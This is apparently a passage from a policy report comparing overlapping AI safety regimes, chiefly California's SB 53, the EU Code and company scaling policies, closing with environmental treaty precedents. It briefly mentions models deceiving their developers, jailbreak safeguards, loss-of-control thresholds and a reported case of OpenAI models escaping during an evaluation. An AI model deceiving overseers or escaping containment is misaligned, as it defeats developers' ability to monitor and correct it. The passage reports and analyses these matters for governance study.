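If the developer is large and files nothing in California by the fifteenth day, it could owe up to $1 million.

A developer that has already reported an incident in Europe can easily write most of its California report. California asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can take the facts from its European report, but it has to explain the reasons under California's own definition. For a large company, checking each event against each legal definition probably takes more work than completing another form.

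California could change its law to accept European incident reports, but accepting them for every kind of incident would leave a gap, because the EU Code has no separate category for a model that deceives its developer. California could instead accept European reports of deaths and keep its own rule on deception. It would still need a copy of each report so that it could respond to an emergency.

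### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, OpenAI asked for much broader recognition. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), asking the state to treat frontier developers as compliant once they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code, or enter into a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified, since it had just announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to testing by the federal center CAISI.

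Lehane argued that the Code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that federal and European bodies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He said inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. He also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could become a patchwork that slowed innovation without improving safety.

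In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to replace a demanding rule with a more convenient one. This criticism has some force because the request would have allowed a developer to sign the Code, break it and still count as compliant in California, which has no power to enforce the Code.

The Code also fails the logical condition on some points. It requires signatories to publish a summary of their safety framework only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework in every case. A federal testing agreement is an even weaker substitute, because it can give experts access to a model without requiring the developer to publish anything, report incidents or protect whistleblowers.

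Lehane's argument about testing is stronger, because a state emergency office is unlikely to have the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. This is a reason for California to use federal test results, but it does not justify waiving the duty to publish a framework, which requires no state testing.

Newsom signed SB 53 the following month without adopting the proposal, so neither signing the EU Code nor entering a federal agreement counts as compliance with the law. SB 53 allows federal substitutes only for incident reporting, and these must be laws, regulations or guidance documents, so a testing agreement would not qualify. A year later, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

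#### A second attempt in Illinois

The letter's two routes reappeared in a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Fortune (2026) described as backed by OpenAI. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for disasters they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It defined a disaster as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

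A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified through either route in Lehane's letter. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* describes the federal route more precisely than the letter does. The federal agency had to have access to the developer's models and permission to release information about its evaluations of the public models, and the developer had to certify its agreement with the agency to the attorney general.

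SB 3444 would also have accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. None of the three enacted laws does this. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page lists the bill's return to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, as the last action. SB 315, which Illinois enacted that July, includes neither the European route nor recognition of other states' laws.

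### Technical standards and mapping tables

Technical standards offer another way to reuse work, because companies in many countries already follow them. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which covers the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to control its AI work. Independent bodies can certify a company against it. The certificate is evidence of how the company is run, but it does not show that a particular model is safe or that the company reported an incident on time.

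Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction about ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. The standard covers a company's processes, whereas AI rules must also cover how a model behaves. A model can behave differently after certification if users give it prompts that nobody tested.

Wasi and colleagues still consider ISO 27001 a useful precedent. They argue that it helped companies comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by turning broad duties into practices that auditors could check. Their mapping table, which matches the requirements of one standard with the nearest ones in another, pairs the GDPR's duty to process data securely with ISO 27001's controls on access, encryption and incident response, for instance. A company can use such a table to find evidence it already has, but it still has to comply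 with the GDPR.

American frontier AI laws refer to technical standards but give certified companies no legal advantage. Illinois will require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, as California already does.

#### The Oxford comparison

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, which applies to any organization, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because that standard covers a whole management system, of which risk management is only one part.

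Their findings can be arranged as a mapping table:

| Safety frameworks | Nearest idea in the technical standards | What does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Risk criteria | The thresholds often lack a clear link to how severe and how likely a harm is |
| A named safety officer or group | Top management and a separate oversight body | Most frameworks do not clearly promise enough resources for the work |
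| Testing by outsiders | Consultation | The standards rarely include outside testing |
| Updates to the framework | Continual improvement | The standards also ask whether the whole system is suitable and effective |
| Incident reporting, in some frameworks | None stated in ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894 | The standards do not explicitly address it |

Each kind of document lacks some requirements found in the other, so following one does not guarantee compliance with the other. A developer could follow ISO/IEC 23894 closely and still have no procedure for reporting incidents to a regulator. Another could set detailed capability thresholds without explaining why it chose them.

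Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the structure of the ISO documents with the specific tests and thresholds of the safety frameworks. Such standards would be difficult to keep current, because ISO reviews its standards every five years, while developers such as Anthropic may revise their frameworks several times in one year.

### Shared compliance records

Mapping every standard directly to every other quickly becomes impractical. Ten standards need 45 tables to cover every pair, but only ten if each is mapped to one common vocabulary. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, which would make almost a million pairs. Most of those pairs would be useless, but a frontier developer could easily need dozens.

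Wasi and colleagues propose a shared record, which they call an AI risk manifest. It would work as follows:

1. A standards body defines a common set of fields and how to measure each one.
2. The developer fills them in for a particular model, in a file that software can read and check.
3. The file travels with the model, and the developer updates it when the model changes.
4. Each regulator reads the same file and applies its own legal thresholds.

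The precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It became common without a treaty, after a US executive order and later purchasing rules required suppliers to provide one. Governments could similarly refuse to buy AI systems that lack a manifest.

The fields that Wasi and colleagues propose cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data. They would help little with SB 53 or the safety chapter of the EU Code, which concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A manifest for those risks would need comparable results from tests of dangerous capabilities, but developers do not yet measure these capabilities in the same way. One error in a shared record could also mislead every regulator that relied on it.

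Illinois has taken a small step in this direction. It will require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in a machine-readable format. WSGR Data Advisor notes that California and New York do not require this. However, the Illinois act does not define common fields, so software could read two companies' summaries without being able to compare their results.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

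Trager and colleagues propose judging how countries supervise AI companies instead of certifying the companies one by one. Their plan has four main parts:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and create an International AI Organization.
2. The organization checks whether each country's laws and regulators meet those standards, and certifies the countries that pass.
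3. Participating countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also stop exporting specialized chips to them.
4. After a transition period, a country may have to adopt these trade restrictions itself to keep its certificate.

The optional fourth part is meant to make enforcement more dependable. When a country breaks an agreement, governments usually have to organize a joint response, and each may prefer to leave the burden to others. Under this plan, the restrictions would already be part of each member's law, so they would apply unless governments acted together to stop them.

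Aviation is the main model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries oversee their airlines but has no power to ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, and the EU and China have related policies. Foreign regulators therefore have a strong reason to meet ICAO's standards.

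A similar system for AI would let governments rely on each other's regulators, at least for the agreed minimum. A developer supervised in one certified country would not have to prove to every other government that it met the same basic rules. Domestic regulators would do the inspections, which could reassure governments that worry about foreign inspectors learning their companies' secrets. Countries could still add stricter requirements, as many do in aviation, so developers would still face some differences between countries' rules.

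The proposal depends on governments agreeing on minimum standards, and their recent agreements on AI have mostly been much vaguer. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and admit others later. The United States would be a difficult case even for a small group, because its main binding rules for frontier developers are state laws. The organization would have to decide whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois were enough to certify the whole country, including companies that operate only in other states.

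## How does one standard change behaviour under the others?

A standard can change how a company behaves under other standards even when no legal clause connects them. This side effect, called a spillover, is positive when it makes the company more likely to meet another standard and negative when it makes the company less likely to do so.

The EU Code probably led Microsoft to broaden the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. Microsoft's first *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set thresholds for three kinds of capability: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberoperations, and advanced autonomy. The February 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation, both of which the EU Code covers.

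But Microsoft also cut its reviews of the framework from every six months to every twelve. The Code requires a review at least every twelve months, and Microsoft wrote in its change log that the new schedule was "to align with regulatory obligations" (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

### Tests and staff that serve several standards

Once a company has hired evaluators and built tests for one standard, keeping a similar promise under another costs much less. To use invented numbers, suppose sharing test results with a government institute costs $3 million if the company must first build the tests, but $100,000 if it already has them. A company might keep the promise at $100,000 but not at $3 million.

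Anthropic's Risk Reports may be an example of one standard changing behaviour under others. The company publishes them every three to six months under its voluntary policy, the RSP. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund think these reports contain broadly the same information as the quarterly reports under SB 53 and the model reports under the EU Code. Anthropic could therefore use one analysis for all three, but this doesn't show that it would have skipped any of them otherwise.

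Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's RSP, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy committed Anthropic to making its models hard to "jailbreak", or trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Meeting that commitment took new filters, changes to production systems, and an officer who coordinated departments with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the RSP, though he is unsure it was worth all the effort.

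Anthropic had these protections in place by May 2025, before the EU Code or SB 53 was finished. Its voluntary promise probably made later legal duties easier to meet. But Karnofsky was judging a policy he had worked on, and outsiders cannot check what Anthropic would have done without it.

### How a company policy became a law

Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, hoped that governments with enough political will would treat voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation. The duty to publish a safety framework began as one company's policy and has since become a state law.

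| Step | Who needs a framework | What the step added | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 | Anthropic | The first published framework | Damage to its reputation |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that sign | A publication deadline of February 2025 | Damage to their reputation |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Updates to the AI Office within five business days, with a change log | Possible action under the AI Act, including fines since August 2026 |
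| SB 53, in force January 2026 | Every large frontier developer | A duty to publish and follow the framework, and to justify material changes within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Seoul commitments spread the practice of publishing frameworks to more companies. Of the 12 developers whose frameworks Zhu collected, seven published their first version in February 2025, the month of the deadline. They were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, whose version was a draft. This timing would be hard to explain without the Seoul deadline.

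The EU Code gave a regulator access to the frameworks and their revisions. SB 53 then extended the duty to large developers that had made no voluntary commitments. California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice but that some reported too little, according to the text in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said it would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally enforceable.

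SB 53 left out the Seoul promise to hold back models that are too dangerous. The framework it requires only has to describe how the developer "approaches" assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. ARI objected that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

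A developer can still promise in its framework to hold back dangerous models, and California could then enforce that promise. But the developer can also leave the promise out, so the law's strength depends partly on what companies volunteer.

### When a legal minimum becomes the target

A company that does more than the law requires may cut back once it knows what regulators will accept. Microsoft's longer review interval is good evidence of this because the company cited regulation as the reason. But the change is small, so it provides little evidence about whether Microsoft would also weaken a costly safeguard.

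Legislators can also treat another state's law as an upper limit on their own. After California settled on disclosure in SB 53, New York and Massachusetts moved their bills closer to it. But Illinois added audits, and California's own agencies now recommend stricter rules, so SB 53 has not been a lasting limit.

A legal minimum based on industry practice can also weaken if that practice weakens. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. If the leading companies adopted weaker practices, a regulator would find it harder to argue that other companies should do more.

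Some frameworks already link one company's safeguards to another's. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, lets the company consider how much risk its model would add beyond the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one developer lowers its standards, such clauses can lower the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

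### Do enforceable duties displace voluntary ones?

There is little evidence that managers have put legal work first and neglected promises that nobody can enforce, though they might do so because safety staff have limited time. The companies that missed the Seoul deadline entirely were mostly not those with the heaviest legal duties. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's newer models even suggests the opposite, since OpenAI had relied on its voluntary framework instead of the one it wrote for regulators.

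Karnofsky describes security work being displaced at Anthropic, but the cause was a voluntary policy. He worries that the Responsible Scaling Policy's focus on protecting model weights led the company to neglect less glamorous security work. He also says that a rigid commitment can divert safety staff from more important tasks and lead people to follow its wording rather than its purpose.

This suggests that a detailed promise can displace other work even if no court can enforce it. Records of staff time before and after January 2026 would show whether legal duties have a stronger effect, but no developer has published such records.

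### Promising less once a promise is enforceable

SB 53 gives large developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. A developer can avoid a fine by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them, and rewording a document is usually cheaper than changing a safety procedure.

The fine alone is a weak incentive for companies of this size, but lawsuits and bad publicity could cost much more. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, which may make company lawyers prefer cautious wording.

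If SB 53 had this effect, we would expect companies to have weakened more of their commitments after it came into force in January 2026 than before. Zhu's study allows a rough test. It compares 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers and checks whether each commitment became stronger or weaker in its scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result.

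The table gives Zhu's counts for 11 of the 12 revisions. It omits the revision to xAI's draft, which contained only one material change. "Weaker" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

| New version | Date | Weaker | Stronger | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
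| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker. The companies also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the weaker share to just under half. The share of existing commitments that became weaker was 78% in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, but the theory predicts a rise. Zhu warns against drawing causal conclusions from so few revisions.

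The counts also depend on judgment. Zhu coded a commitment as weaker if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

#### xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI's revisions fit the theory best, but only in part. In February 2025, its draft framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that the August version said only that xAI "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases also became "may notify".

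xAI issued its next version on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. If the company had been trying to reduce its legal exposure, this was an obvious time to remove promises, but it strengthened three, added five and weakened only one.

xAI made the larger retreat in June 2026. Until then, it had said it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That limit was lenient, but outsiders could check it. The new version of the document refers instead to "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which resembles the wording of the EU rules. xAI may have adapted the document to European law and lost a measurable promise in the process.

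Zhu found no published explanation for this revision, although by then SB 53 required developers to justify material changes. The law does not define "material", and xAI may have published a justification that Zhu did not find.

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Stelling and colleagues list several ways in which it was weaker than version 2.0:

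- The old version set a threshold for models that made AI research much faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. The new one compares them only with "historical rates".
- Google DeepMind had said it "will" update its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough. It now said it "may" do so if necessary.
- Three named councils that oversaw decisions became an "appropriate governance function".

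In April 2026, with SB 53 in force, Google DeepMind strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Stelling and colleagues stress that a company can improve its internal practice while simplifying its public document. Some changes may also correct badly designed promises. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened unless the company explains the change.

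#### What companies explain

Meta stated one of the most important changes to its framework directly in its change log. Under the earlier version, the company would not release a model in the high-risk category. The 2026 version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

Such explanations are often incomplete. Where companies published an account of a revision, Zhu judged that it failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes, though about half of these were partly mentioned. The accounts omitted or obscured 70% of changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. The share of changes not clearly identified was 60% before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, so the law's requirement to justify changes has not obviously made revisions easier to follow.

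SB 53 requires a justification for changes, but not a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes requiring a list that also gives the direction of each change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most RSP revisions, but did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026.

### Anthropic's February 2026 policy

In earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic promised to pause development or delay a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 drops this promise and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry.

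Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do, but security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. The company also introduced Risk Reports and a "roadmap" of public safety goals.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

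Karnofsky puts more weight on design flaws in the old policy. The policy implied that Anthropic would need security against state-backed attackers once its models reached certain capabilities, which the company's leaders thought could happen within two years. He saw no way to build that security in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. According to Williams and Freund, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger such burdens, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

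#### The critics

Many critics saw a broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

A clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think the promise was therefore always conditional, but they say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding.

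The revision could also affect other companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asked why anyone else should make such commitments if Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund also worry that rivals will use the revision as an excuse, but they still prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep.

#### Did SB 53 cause the change?

SB 53 was probably not the main cause of the revision, although the revision came less than two months after the law took effect. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since well before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic already had a separate compliance document for California, so dropping the promise from the RSP did little to reduce its exposure to fines.

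Anthropic's RSP and its compliance document still affect each other. Zhu found that Anthropic removed some promises about security audits from the RSP, while the compliance document includes a shorter statement that Anthropic regularly tests and independently reviews its security controls. In July 2026 Anthropic also changed a threshold in the compliance document to match the latest RSP. Revising the voluntary policy can therefore change what California can enforce.

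### OpenAI's changed position on SB 53

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes this as only a change of emphasis, because OpenAI did not name SB 53 in its 2025 letter to Newsom. But the recognition OpenAI requested in that letter would have greatly reduced what California required of the company.

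Besides monitoring during training and evaluation, the company now wanted the law to require cybersecurity throughout development. There are several possible explanations:

- **It learned from the Hugging Face intrusion.** OpenAI's models had escaped during an evaluation, one of the stages its proposal covers.
- **It wanted rivals to bear the same costs.** OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would impose similar costs on its competitors.
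- **It wanted to keep smaller competitors out.** Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could create a "moat" around established companies. This depends on who would have to comply, since SB 53's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue.
- **It wanted to repair its reputation.** The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, when it had reason to reassure regulators and investors.
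- **It wanted a national standard.** OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws become the basis for a federal one. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼*, reports that in July the company had already supported a common state baseline with published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

These motives are compatible, and Kimura himself said the rules might be needed even if they also helped OpenAI. The July position suggests the intrusion was not the only reason for the August request.

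California's debate over its agencies' November recommendations may provide better evidence. If OpenAI supports only measures it has already paid for, the explanation about rivals' costs becomes more likely. If it also supports rules that would mainly constrain OpenAI, such as faster incident reporting or state-ordered shutdowns, a real change of view becomes more likely.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

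Similar wording in a law and a company's framework does not show which influenced the other, because SB 53 drew on existing practice and, as CSIS points out, the same few people worked on several of the standards.

The dates also make it hard to tell which standard caused a change. Companies could prepare for SB 53 from September 2025, months before it took effect, and the EU Code had appeared that July. In 2026, the release of Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion gave developers other reasons to change their policies. Finally, most of the evidence comes from published documents, because outside checks on compliance remain limited, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

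### Comparing signatories of the EU Code with other companies

Researchers could compare companies that signed the Code's safety chapter with companies that did not, before and after the EU gained the power to fine them in August 2026. They would calculate:

estimated effect = change among signatories − change among non-signatories

Suppose signatories published evidence for 50% of their Seoul promises before August 2026 and 70% a year later, while the figure for non-signatories rose from 40% to 52%. (These figures are invented.) The estimated effect would be 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points. Subtracting the non-signatories' increase removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as public concern about escaped models.

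The researchers should measure promises that the Code does not require companies to keep. Otherwise they would be measuring compliance with the Code, not a spillover. A positive result would suggest that work done for the Code helped companies keep other promises. A negative result would suggest that this work displaced those promises or made companies more cautious about promising anything.

The comparison would have serious limits. Companies chose whether to sign, so the groups may have differed from the start. The AI Act also binds non-signatories that offer covered models in the EU, so the comparison would test the effect of signing rather than the effect of the fines. Few non-signatories are suitable, since Meta has a safety framework but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai apparently do not.

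Comparing documents from the same company would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for regulators and a voluntary policy, written under the same management and in response to the same events. If enforceability makes companies cautious, promises on the same subject should be weaker or vaguer in the regulatory document than in the voluntary one.

Outsiders cannot yet properly assess how one standard changes Anthropic's behaviour under the others, because Zhu could not obtain the first three versions of the company's compliance framework. The AI Office is better placed to do so, since signatories must send it every update to the frameworks they keep under the Code.

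## What does the record of older overlapping treaties show?

Most AI safety standards are less than three years old, so their long-term effects are not yet known. Some environmental treaties have overlapped since the 1980s, and scientists can measure the pollution these treaties cover without relying on governments' reports. The results vary widely. European treaties on acid rain appear to have reduced carbon dioxide as well, while a climate treaty rewarded factories for producing more of a powerful greenhouse gas.

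### Framework conventions and protocols

Environmental treaties often come in two stages. Governments first agree on a framework convention, which sets goals and broad duties and usually creates a secretariat and a regular conference of member states. They then negotiate separate treaties, called protocols, with more specific duties. Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a state usually must join the convention before it can join a protocol. But a state in the convention can still refuse any of the protocols.

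The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which covers Europe and North America, shows how selective states can be about which agreements they join. Its members promised to reduce air pollution "as far as possible" but set no numerical targets. Eight protocols followed, including the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required each party to cut its sulfur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, counted 49 parties to the convention but only 22 to the Helsinki Protocol.

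Greece, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom did not join the Helsinki Protocol but signed the next sulfur protocol, agreed in Oslo in 1994. The new protocol replaced the uniform cut with a separate limit for each country, based partly on how much pollution local ecosystems could absorb. The four countries may have preferred targets that fitted their circumstances, or cutting sulfur may have become cheaper by then.

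Protocols can also take a long time. Villalobos and Maas compared the dates on which several conventions and their follow-up agreements entered into force:

| Framework convention | Follow-up agreement | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (Vienna) | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
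| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |

Some of these intervals exaggerate the delay. Governments negotiated the Paris Agreement after years of experience with Kyoto, for example, so it was not simply a task left over from the original convention.

### Did the sulfur protocols change anything?

Whether the sulfur protocols were deep or shallow depends on how far states would have cut their emissions without them. Suppose two neighboring countries can each cut sulfur emissions in units. The first unit costs a country $1 million, the second $2 million, the third $3 million and so on. Each unit brings both countries $4 million in benefits, whichever of them makes the cut. (These numbers are invented.)

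Acting alone, each country cuts four units, because a fifth would cost it $5 million and bring it only $4 million. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Together they do best by cutting eight units each, since the eighth costs a country $8 million and brings the pair $8 million.

A treaty requiring four units would therefore change nothing. A treaty requiring eight would leave each country $6 million better off than no treaty would, but it would be hard to maintain. If one country went back to four units while its neighbor stayed at eight, it would save $26 million in costs and lose $16 million in benefits, for a gain of $10 million.

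Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, used estimated costs and benefits to compare the protocol's targets with the Nash equilibrium and the best joint result. They found that the targets were no great advance, and that more ambitious ones would have failed because countries had strong incentives to leave the cuts to others. Their conclusion depends on the estimates, since nobody can observe what governments would have done without the protocol.

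#### Comparing members with other countries

In a 2007 working paper, Aakvik and Tjøtta analyzed emissions data from 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced sulfur emissions by about 3% a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4%. But the published version, *Do collective actions clear common air?* (2011), found no significant effect of either protocol, using a model that let each country's emissions follow their own curved trend.

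Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argued that such trends absorb most of the effect researchers are trying to find. Isaksen instead used a method called synthetic control. For each country that ratified a protocol, Isaksen built a weighted average of countries that did not, with weights chosen so that the average closely matched the ratifying country's earlier emissions. Any later difference between the two is the estimated effect. Isaksen used worldwide data from 1970 to 2008 and left out Germany and the former Soviet and Yugoslav states, whose economies changed radically for other reasons.

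| Protocol | Pollutant | Start of the comparison | Emissions after five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 | Sulfur dioxide | 1980 | 23% lower | 22% lower |
| Sofia, 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | 1987 | 11% lower | 18% lower |
| Geneva, 1991 | Volatile organic compounds | 1990 | 15% lower | 20% lower |

The Helsinki result depends heavily on the starting date. Isaksen chose 1980, the baseline year for the 30% cut, because governments might have acted before they had a formal duty. With that starting date, the whole effect appears by 1985, the year governments agreed on the protocol. When Isaksen started the comparison in 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the estimate was small and statistically insignificant.

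Governments may have cut sulfur because of the 1979 convention and the negotiations that followed it. Or, as Isaksen acknowledges, countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to ratify. Either way, there is little evidence that Helsinki's binding target produced further cuts once it was in force. The estimates for Sofia and Geneva are better evidence that protocols matter, because those comparisons start only a year before governments agreed on the text.

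### Do acid rain treaties also reduce carbon dioxide?

A treaty that limits sulfur to reduce acid rain could help or hinder climate policy, depending on how power plants comply. A coal-fired plant emits both sulfur and carbon dioxide. If its owner cuts sulfur by switching to natural gas, carbon dioxide falls too. If the owner instead installs a scrubber, which removes sulfur from the exhaust, the plant uses more energy and emits more carbon dioxide.

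Slechten and Verardi, in *Measuring the impact of multiple air-pollution agreements on global CO2 emissions*, tested this with data on 150 countries from 1970 to 2008. Largely the same countries had ratified the seven air-pollution protocols with numerical targets, often within a few years of one another. The researchers could not separate the effects of each protocol, so they counted how many each country had ratified.

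They estimated that each additional protocol reduced a country's carbon dioxide emissions by 2.4% in the short term. Emissions in one year strongly influence those in the next, so the effect builds up:

long-term effect = short-term effect ÷ (1 − share carried over to the next year) = 2.4% ÷ (1 − 0.706) ≈ 8.2%

Joining the 1979 convention had no significant effect by itself, which suggests that the specific targets mattered more than membership.

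Countries that ratify many protocols may also care more about the climate. To deal with this, Slechten and Verardi looked for something that predicts ratification but doesn't otherwise affect emissions. They chose whether a country had abolished the death penalty, reasoning that progressive societies both abolish it and join treaties sooner. But such societies may also adopt climate policies of their own, so this only partly solves the problem.

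The estimated total effect also seems too large. The study estimates that EU emissions would have been 41% higher in 2008 without the protocols. Aichele and Felbermayr, whose work it cites, estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, which targets greenhouse gases directly, reduced its members' domestic carbon dioxide emissions by only about 7%. The study is therefore better evidence that the acid rain treaties reduced carbon dioxide emissions than of the size of the reduction.

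### Montreal, Kyoto and HFC-23

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limits greenhouse gases. They came to conflict in several steps:

1. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers replaced the gases that did the most damage to the ozone layer with HCFCs, which do less damage, and HFCs, which do almost none.
2. Many of these substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases. Kyoto included HFCs among the gases that industrialized countries had to limit, so one treaty encouraged the use of chemicals that the other restricted.
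3. Factories that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. Kyoto's credit scheme for developing countries, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.
4. A factory that destroyed a tonne of HFC-23 could therefore earn about 11,700 credits. It sold them to buyers in industrialized countries, who counted them toward their own targets.
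5. The credits could be worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, so a factory could make money by producing more waste.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year. If its HFC-23 waste amounts to 1.4% of production, which was good practice at the time, it can destroy 140 tonnes and earn about 1.6 million credits. If it runs less efficiently and produces 3% waste, it can destroy 300 tonnes and earn about 3.5 million credits. At an invented price of $10 per credit, the factory earns almost $19 million more by running less efficiently.

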